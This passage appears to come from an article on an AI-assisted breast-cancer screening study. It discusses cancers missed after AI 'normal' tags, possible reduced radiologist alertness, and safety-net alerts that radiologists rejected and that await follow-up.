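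That estimate can't include cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed. Radiologists found 1.3 cancers per 10,000 normal-tagged examinations in the AI group and 2.3 in the control group, where they did not use the AI viewer. The tag may have made them less alert, but the difference is barely larger than chance would explain, and they recalled slightly more women with normal-tagged examinations in the AI group. The radiologists also rejected 1,156 safety-net alerts, and it will take two to three years of follow-up to learn how many of those women had cancer.
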